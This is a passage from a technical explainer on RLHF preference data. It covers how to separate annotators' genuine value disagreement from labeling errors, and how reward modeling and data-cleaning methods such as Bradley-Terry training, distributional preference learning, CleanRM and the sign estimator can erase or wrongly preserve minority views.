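Pooling saves a lot of data. With plenty of single labels, 30 repeat pairs leave one item's τ uncertain by up to 0.36 either way. The average τ over 100 such items is uncertain by only about 0.036, if all the pairs come from different people. With few single labels, the developer also has to correct a bias. Saravanan and colleagues show that the simple estimate of τ is too low by (1 − μ²)/n on average, where n is the number of single labels. With ten labels and a 70/30 split, the bias is 0.084. Averaging over items does not remove this bias, but their corrected formula does.

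An average τ does not show the value for any particular item. An average of 0.40 could mean that every item has a τ of 0.40, or that half have 0.80 and half have zero. Some statistical models compromise by pulling each item's estimate toward the average, most strongly where there are few repeats. This reduces the typical error, but it can hide an unusual item on which a few people have a firm conviction.

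Chew and colleagues warn that a large person-by-item component does not prove that annotators hold different values, since it can include lasting misreadings of particular items. They still recommend collecting repeated judgments, having the same annotators label the same items, and recording annotators' backgrounds, and they expect the added cost to be modest.

### Three items with the same split

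The developer has to decide what to do with a particular item by looking at that item's repeats, abstentions and reasons, because pooled figures aren't enough. For example, three items might all split 70/30 under a forced choice.

The first is the dementia item. In the second, a user pastes in a long train timetable and asks for the last train on Sunday that arrives before noon. Answer A is right, while answer B names a train that doesn't run on Sundays, according to a footnote. In the third, a user who can't come on Saturday asks for a message to tell Sam. Answer A is warm and chatty, and answer B is short and formal.

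| | Timetable | Dementia | Message to Sam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 70% A, 30% B | 70% A, 30% B | 70% A, 30% B |
| One annotator's two answers differ | 40% of the time | 18% of the time | 25% of the time |
| τ | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Abstentions when allowed | 2% | 4% | 50% |
| Main reason given | "I missed the footnote" | "It is wrong to deceive her" | "It depends who Sam is" |
| Decision | Correct the labels | Preserve the disagreement | Rewrite the question |

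On the timetable item, annotators contradict themselves almost as often as they contradict each other. Once they see the footnote, they all choose A, so the developer can correct the votes for B. Without the annotators' reasons, the low τ wouldn't justify this correction, because people torn between two good answers could produce the same numbers. The reasons also help guard against sampling error. With 64 repeat pairs and 512 single labels, the estimate of τ for this item would exceed 0.15 about one time in five, and the rule would then preserve the disagreement even though it came from a missed footnote.

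On the dementia item, 21 of the 100 annotators choose B both times. Six of them expect the grandmother to remember the news, and they switch to A once the developer explains how the illness affects memory. The other 15 object to the deception. If an error is a label that the annotator would withdraw once informed and calm, the split to preserve is 85/15, not 70/30. A developer who counts only slips as errors would also keep the six votes for B.

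On the message item, 45% choose A, 5% choose B and half abstain when they can. τ is above the threshold because the people with a preference stick to it, so a developer with only repeats would personalize the model. The abstentions and reasons show that the prompt lacks a fact people need. The developer can write two versions, one where Sam is a close friend and one where Sam is the user's manager, and collect new labels for both. If people still split on those, the developer can judge each version separately.

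### Routing items with a model

Some projects might prefer to have a trained model sort the items. *Separating Value Disagreement from Data Uncertainty in Pluralistic Preference Data* (2026) proposes a model that could route each item to either "collect more annotators" or "preserve disagreement". The model is meant to distinguish items with too few labels from items on which people would still disagree no matter how many the developer asked.

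Uncertainty estimates from an ensemble, a set of models trained on the same task, tend to mix these up. The proposed model learns the population's average preference and the spread of preferences separately, so that training one estimate does not directly affect the other. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a related design in which several output layers share one encoder, and the model learns its estimate of disagreement directly from the distribution of annotators' labels. "Credal" means the model represents its uncertainty with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one.

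On artificial data with known answers, the routing model was substantially better than the baseline at ranking items by how much they needed more data, and it still recovered the spread of preferences. The researchers also tried it on contested items from HelpSteer3, a collection of human preference data that *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes as covering diverse tasks and languages. There, the model's two estimates were less correlated than the baseline's, which rose and fell together. In a simulation with held-out annotators, the routing went in the predicted direction.

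The researchers call the routing rule a candidate and the simulation preliminary. Lower correlation doesn't show that either estimate is right. The model's measure of spread is only a proxy for value disagreement, since a 70/30 split has the same spread whether people hold different values or some of them missed a footnote. With enough labels, all three items in the table could go to "preserve disagreement", because the rule has no option to correct labels or rewrite a question. The rule may still help a developer decide which items need more single labels before paying for repeat labels.

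### Checking quality without punishing dissent

Some annotators will click at random under any design, and the developer needs a way to find them. Filtering people by how often they agree with the majority also removes annotators who hold minority views. Suppose a project tests every annotator on ten items and keeps those who get at least eight right. The table shows how many would pass if the test used uncontested items, and how many would pass if it used items from the project's ordinary data and counted the majority's answer as correct.

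| Annotator | Pass on uncontested items | Pass when scored against the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, agrees with the majority, slips 3% of the time | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Careful, dissents from the majority on 40% of ordinary items | 99.7% | 17% |
| Guesses | 5% | 5% |

Both tests remove nearly all the guessers, but the comparison with the majority also removes five in six of the principled dissenters. A low agreement score for the whole project is also poor grounds for rejecting people's work. *Collect, Measure, Repeat* notes that such a score can reflect a subjective task, unsuitable guidelines or unsuitable raters.

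Checks should therefore use what *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* calls manifest content, where a different answer is probably a mistake, such as a comparison between a sensible answer and gibberish. The developer should have people with different views review the checks first, because an item that seems uncontested to the research team may be contested by others.

Easy checks can miss careless reading, since someone may spot gibberish but skim a long prompt about a grandmother. Two researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed stressed that gold labels, the reference answers for such checks, must be representative of what the project wants to measure. To test for skimming, a developer can add a factual question to the contested item itself, such as how long ago the husband died. People on both sides of the moral question can answer it equally well.

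Repeated items can also help check quality by showing whether annotators agree with their own earlier labels. Two of the interviewees saw particular benefits in this test, and one called it "low-hanging fruit". But an annotator who contradicts herself on a dilemma may feel torn, so a developer should count inconsistency against her only on uncontested items. If she gets the factual question wrong, the developer can show her the relevant sentence and let her answer again, so that she doesn't lose a vote over one careless reading. Practice rounds and short sessions reduce such mistakes.

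## What training does with misjudged disagreement

Most developers train on existing preference data, which lack the repeats, abstentions or reasons that would show why annotators disagreed. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two such datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of chatbot answers, each compared by four annotators. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored both answers in each pair from 1 to 5, with the higher score marking the preferred answer. Annotators preferred different answers on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference.

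The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories.

| Cause of disagreement | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | Told to pretend to be a database server, one answer describes the server and the other shows its command line | 20% | 22% |
| Style: length | 356 words or 53 on whether a gold or silver necklace is the better gift | 38% | 44% |
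| Style: format | A numbered list or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style: taste | Two nonsense-verse recipes for refried beans | 14% | 22% |
| Style: complexity | Schrödinger's cat with or without the history of quantum theory | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal: safety | Whether to list ways to discipline a pet physically | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal: ability | Whether to attempt a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
| Refusal: comply or refuse | Whether to help design a game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
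| Refusal: two ways of refusing | Two replies that reject the premise of a loaded question | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the answers | An answer recommends a method for a different mathematical problem | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to about 160% because a pair can have several causes. Length was the most common cause in both datasets. Refusals are the cause closest to value disagreement, and they were common only in MultiPref.

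Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences, not annotators' errors. But the last row doesn't give the rate of labeling noise, because it counts the chatbot's errors. One annotator may have missed a false statement, while another noticed it and thought it minor. Misclicks can't be detected from the texts either, so a reader who sees a long answer and a short one will attribute the disagreement to length. The researchers agreed only moderately about the causes (κ of 0.59 and 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement). Their study shows that there was a sensible reason to disagree about most disputed pairs, but not how many annotators disagreed for that reason.

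They then checked whether reward models react differently when people are divided. One model, trained on combined HelpSteer2 scores, put the two answers 1.57 points apart when no annotator rejected the majority's choice and 1.34 points apart when annotators strongly preferred opposite answers. Treating small gaps as a sign of dispute identified divided pairs no better than guessing, with ROC AUCs between 0.40 and 0.49 across the standard reward models. Training on every individual label instead of the majority's did not help. A chatbot acting as a judge did no better, declaring a winner on 74% of the divided MultiPref pairs and 73% of the pairs where people agreed.

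### What a single reward recovers

A single reward can represent a divided pair only as a near tie, which also describes two answers of equal quality. Often it can't represent the votes at all. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that Bradley-Terry training minimizes

Σ w(pair) · KL(observed vote share, predicted vote share),

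where KL is a standard measure of the mismatch between two distributions and w(pair) is how often the data compare that pair. If some reward reproduces all the vote shares, training finds it. Otherwise the result is a compromise that depends on which pairs the developer happened to collect.

Suppose the dementia item again has a third answer that changes the subject. A camp of 70% ranks comfort first, changing the subject second and honesty third, and the other 30% reverses that order. All three comparisons then split 70/30. But odds multiply in a Bradley-Terry model, so if comfort beats changing the subject by 7 to 3, and changing the subject beats honesty by 7 to 3, comfort should beat honesty by 49 to 9, or 84% of the time.

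| Comparisons in the data | Predicted support for honesty against comfort |
|---|---|
| Almost only comfort against honesty | 30% |
| All three pairs equally often | 24% |
| Almost never comfort against honesty | 16% |

The minority's apparent size can thus fall by nearly half without anyone changing their mind.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe the general problem as hidden context: anything that affects the labels but that the reward model doesn't receive as input. The annotator's identity is hidden context, and so are the instructions, the day of the week and a random misjudgment. They also prove the Borda count result mentioned earlier: if the data compare all pairs equally often, the fitted reward ranks answers by their average share of wins. The reason is short. At the best fit, each answer's predicted wins add up to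 its observed wins:

Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b P(a preferred to b).

The left side increases with an answer's reward, so answers with more observed wins must have higher rewards. The rule shares a known weakness of Borda elections, in which voters can gain by misreporting their preferences.

Counting how often people prefer one response to another doesn't measure how strongly they prefer it. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot to advise high school students on college admissions. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US program for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, although the few low-income users lose far more from the omission than the others gain from having a little less to read.

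*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives numbers for a case of this kind. Suppose 70% of users prefer an answer without the grant, with a reward gap of 1, and 30% prefer one that includes it, with a larger gap.

| Minority's gap | Average gap in favor of leaving the grant out | Votes for leaving it out | Gap that training recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 59% | 0.37 |
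| 3 | −0.20 | 53% | 0.10 |
| 10 | −2.30 | 51% | 0.05 |
| 100 | −29.30 | 51% | 0.05 |

Once the minority votes for the grant nearly every time, caring more about it has almost no further effect. Aouad and colleagues prove that, when the features of the answers follow a normal distribution, standard training weights people's preferences by the variance of their choices. On a single pair, someone who picks each answer half the time gets a weight of 0.25, and someone who picks one answer 95% of the time gets about 0.05.

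Giving consistent people more weight would not be a safe remedy, because the fact-checker who misread the task is as consistent as his colleague.

### Learning the spread of rewards

Distributional preference learning, the remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, gives each answer a range of rewards. In one version the range is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, so that

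P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. From the fitted model they calculate r², the share of the variation in rewards that comes from the answers and not from hidden context.

They tested this on an Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The model's input did not include which standard applied to each comparison. The model's r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels alone and 0.77 on the harmlessness labels alone, but 0.53 on the mixture. The drop correctly indicated that something was missing from the data.

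The spread doesn't show whether annotators hold different values or each of them wavers. In both cases, a 70% vote for A means that the gap between the means is about 0.52 times the combined standard deviation. Either could also explain the shortfall from 1 in the two unmixed files. A developer can use a wide spread to decide where to ask annotators again, but can't predict their answers from it.

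Acting on the spread without knowing its cause has mixed effects. Siththaranjan and colleagues ranked answers by a nearly worst-case reward, the lowest 1% of each range. On prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, the standard reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time, compared with 13% for a cautious version. The cautious version's accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model. On the dementia item, the same caution would count against both comfort and honesty and would probably favor changing the subject, which is few people's first choice.

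Detecting divided pairs is also hard in practice. Zhang and colleagues trained similar models on all the individual labels, including ties and degrees of preference. The best had an AUC of 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2, better than a single reward but still wrong on more than a third of comparisons between a divided pair and an agreed one. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) got a similar result in *What Majority Labels Hide* with 6,731 Arabic YouTube comments, each labeled for sexism by three speakers of its dialect. They trained some models on vote shares and others to predict each annotator separately, and neither kind reliably found the contested comments.

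### Treating dissent as noise

Many developers instead try to remove the disagreement before or during training. A simple method drops labels with a high loss, which are those to which the model assigns a low probability. If a model gives A a probability of 0.7, a vote for A has a loss of −ln 0.7 = 0.36 and a vote for B has a loss of −ln 0.3 = 1.20. The method drops the votes for B first, regardless of why they were cast. It assumes that each item has one true preference and that the model has mostly learned it.

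Other filters judge labels by a standard other than the model. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* estimates how each training label affects performance on a validation set and removes the harmful ones, so the people who labeled the validation set decide what is harmful. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) flags suspect pairs with Cleanlab, a program for finding label errors. It acknowledges that preference data rely on subjective evaluation but classifies the extra disagreement on ambiguous prompts as instance-dependent noise.

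Reversing a label goes further than deleting it. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs and kept 26 million. One of their filters keeps a pair only if its label agrees with both a "gold" reward model and either AI judges or their best current model. The gold model is trained on human-verified labels to approximate the true human preference. They then reversed labels on discarded pairs and trained on those pairs too. This raised their best model's average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6.

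That gain suggests that many of the discarded labels were wrong, and most of them did not come from human annotators. But if a benchmark counts only one answer as correct, a model can score higher by losing minority views. Applying the same step to the dementia item would change a principled vote for honesty into a vote for comfort.

### CleanRM and the choice of clean labels

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, estimate a separate error rate for every item, using a few labels that they assume to be clean. Their method works on ratings of single answers as good or bad:

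1. A network reads each prompt and answer and estimates μ, the chance that people rate a truly good answer as bad, and ν, the chance that they rate a truly bad one as good.
2. The method uses these rates to undo the noise. With good scored as 1 and bad as 0, a rating r becomes (r − ν)/(1 − μ − ν).
3. The network adjusts its estimates until the corrected ratings resemble the clean ones. Optimal transport measures the resemblance as the lowest total cost of matching the two sets, where a match costs more if the ratings or the texts differ.
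4. The reward model trains on a loss corrected with the same rates.

The last step can silence a minority without deleting a single label. Suppose 30% of annotators rate the honest answer to the granddaughter as good, the clean labels indicate that it is bad, and the network settles on μ = ν = 0.3. Let L₁ be the ordinary training loss for the rating "good" and L₀ the loss for "bad". The corrected losses are (0.7·L₁ − 0.3·L₀)/0.4 for "good" and (0.7·L₀ − 0.3·L₁)/0.4 for "bad". Averaged over the pool, they give

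0.3 · (0.7·L₁ − 0.3·L₀)/0.4 + 0.7 · (0.7·L₀ − 0.3·L₁)/0.4 = L₀,

which is the loss if everyone had rated the answer as bad.

The paper gives an example in which two answers are both reasonable, but one offers practical help and the other offers empathy. Pan and colleagues write that annotators who value emotional validation may choose empathy even when the true preference is for practical help, and they count that choice as noise.

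Their experiments can't show whether it is. The researchers treated the existing scores in three datasets as the truth, kept 5% of them as clean labels, and artificially flipped some of the others. On HelpSteer, an ordinary reward model had an r² of −0.19 on clean test data, worse than always predicting the average, and CleanRM raised it to 0.34. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, it rose from 0.65 to 0.80. The method can therefore undo errors that the researchers added, but any disagreement behind the original scores was already part of what they treated as the truth.

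The result then depends on who supplies the clean labels. Pan and colleagues suggest expert audits or repeated annotation. An audit settles value disagreements according to the experts' values, and repeated annotation followed by a vote settles them according to the majority's. A developer could instead use labels that annotators confirmed after learning the facts. For the dementia item, these would split 85/15. The correction formula allows the true label to be a probability, so in principle the method could correct for misclicks and false beliefs while keeping the 15 principled votes.

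### What cleaning removes

Few experiments have measured what happens to dissenters when developers clean data, because projects rarely keep the labels they reject. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) considered 22 datasets and found only two that had both several annotators per item and the responses of known spammers. In one, 123 people rated the safety of 350 chatbot conversations, and the project's quality checks flagged 19 as spammers. In the other, 207 online workers answered 16 questions about their work, and 40 were spammers.

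The researchers scored annotators with three common methods and removed those with the lowest scores. The methods included average agreement with other annotators and MACE, the model with one true label per item. On the safety data, two of the methods helped slightly when they removed the lowest 2% to 4%. On the worker survey, no method identified spammers more accurately than assuming there were none. Once about 5% had been removed, removing more people moved the average labels further from those of the genuine annotators, and the methods often removed people who disagreed instead of spammers.

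The methods fail partly because they are designed to detect spammers who answer at random. Most real spammers answered much like everyone else, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. On a subjective task, someone who always picks the most common answer agrees with others fairly often, while a careful dissenter doesn't. The result is evidence against using agreement to clean opinion data, though it comes from only two datasets and the spammer labels could be wrong.

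*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) compares a minority's labels with the choices of a general reward model and trains a model for that minority on only the labels that differ, which are between a third and a half of the total. A developer who filtered for agreement with the general model would delete those labels, so the study gives an idea of how much a similar filter could remove from preference data.

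### Keeping errors as if they were views

The opposite mistake is to preserve labels that annotators would withdraw. On the timetable item, for example, 30% of annotators missed the footnote and chose the wrong train. If a developer trains one chatbot on these votes, the harm may be small. With the penalty weight of 0.1 used earlier, training would turn the 70/30 split into odds of about 4,800 to 1 for the right train, but with a weight of 1, the chatbot would name the wrong train 30% of the time. Training a separate chatbot for each annotator type could do more harm, because one of them might learn to ignore footnotes and tell its users the wrong train every time.

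Errors also waste data. Liu and colleagues found that 12 million additional pairs did not improve their initial reward model until they had curated them. In the CleanRM experiments, a chatbot that learned from the uncorrected reward model scored 0.67 on a safety test, compared with 0.79 after correction. The errors in that comparison were artificial, so it shows that noise can do harm but doesn't measure the harm in a typical file.

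Keeping every vote can also make predictions worse on the easy cases. Bazaid and Zubiaga found that training on vote shares brought predictions closer to the annotators on contested comments but further from them on unanimous ones. A model designed to detect group differences may detect too many. In simulations by Ivey and colleagues, NUTMEG, which gives each group its own true label, overestimated disagreement when the groups rarely disagreed and underestimated it when they disagreed very often.

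### Training on mixed preferences

Some methods allow for differences between people by changing how training combines their votes. Aouad and colleagues' sign estimator keeps a single reward but uses only which answer wins, not by how much. It replaces the usual loss with one that counts the labels the reward predicts correctly. The justification is that if people's preferences are spread symmetrically around the average, the answer with more votes also has the higher average reward.

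*The Sign Estimator* tests its method on 200 simulated people based on long interviews with real Americans, using a language model to predict the simulated people's preferences. The method's estimated weights on the answers' features were 41 degrees from the true average, compared with 63 degrees for standard training. The share of pairs on which the reward favored the wrong answer fell from 12% to 8%. Sorting people into groups with an EM algorithm helped with two groups but did worse with three or five, possibly because each group had too little data. A later version of the paper also reports more accurate predictions on real human-feedback data.

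The sign estimator would not help the low-income students. The answer without the grant has more than half the votes, so the estimator picks it too. The estimator corrects the average when differences in preference are balanced across the population, but a small group with a strong view usually makes them unbalanced, as it does in this example.

Separate rewards can represent such a group. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated 60 raters in three groups, who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. A single reward for everyone predicted 46.9% of the choices, worse than chance. Clustering the data and training a reward for each cluster raised this to 67.9% and narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 points.

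Each group in the simulation had 20 raters, who followed their group's preference only 80% to 85% of the time, although the paper describes one group as the majority and the setting as free of noise. The simulation therefore shows that averaging can serve conflicting groups badly even when none is a minority. It doesn't test whether clustering can distinguish a group with different values from one that misread the instructions, because the researchers simulated no misreadings.

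### Signs of each mistake

After cleaning a dataset, a developer should check how many labels each annotator lost. An annotator who slips on 3% of items should lose about 3% of their labels. One who loses 40% is either careless or a consistent dissenter, and their answers on uncontested items can show which. The developer can also compare how well models trained on the data before and after cleaning predict each annotator's labels. If accuracy rises overall but falls for annotators who did well on the uncontested items, the cleaning has probably removed their views.

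If annotators' backgrounds are recorded, a developer can test whether the rejected labels come disproportionately from particular groups. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) offers a statistic that compares the polarization between groups with the amount expected by chance. The statistic pools all the comments in a dataset, which helps when each comment has few annotators. A clear group pattern is evidence against random error, though a group can share a misunderstanding. A minority spread across all the groups would produce no pattern.

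Developers can detect preserved errors by using questions with checkable answers. If the chatbots for two annotator types disagree about train times as well as about dementia, at least one type includes people who make mistakes. Adding another type should also improve predictions of new labels from the same annotators. If it doesn't, the type may only reflect chance in the sample. Before trusting a method that reports group disagreement, a developer can run it on factual items that all the groups have labeled. Any disagreement it finds there is error, even if members of a group consistently make the same mistake.
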